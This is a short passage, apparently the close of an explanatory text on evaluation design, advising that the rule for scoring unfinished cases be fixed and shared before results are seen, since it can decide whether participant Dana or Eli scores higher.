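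Finally, the evaluator should decide how to treat unfinished cases before seeing any results, because that rule alone can determine whether Dana or Eli scores higher. Participants also need to know the rule before they start. If unfinished cases count as zero, they should make sure to answer all 20, but if the system's suggestion takes effect in those cases, they can spend the whole time on the cases where thinking helps most.
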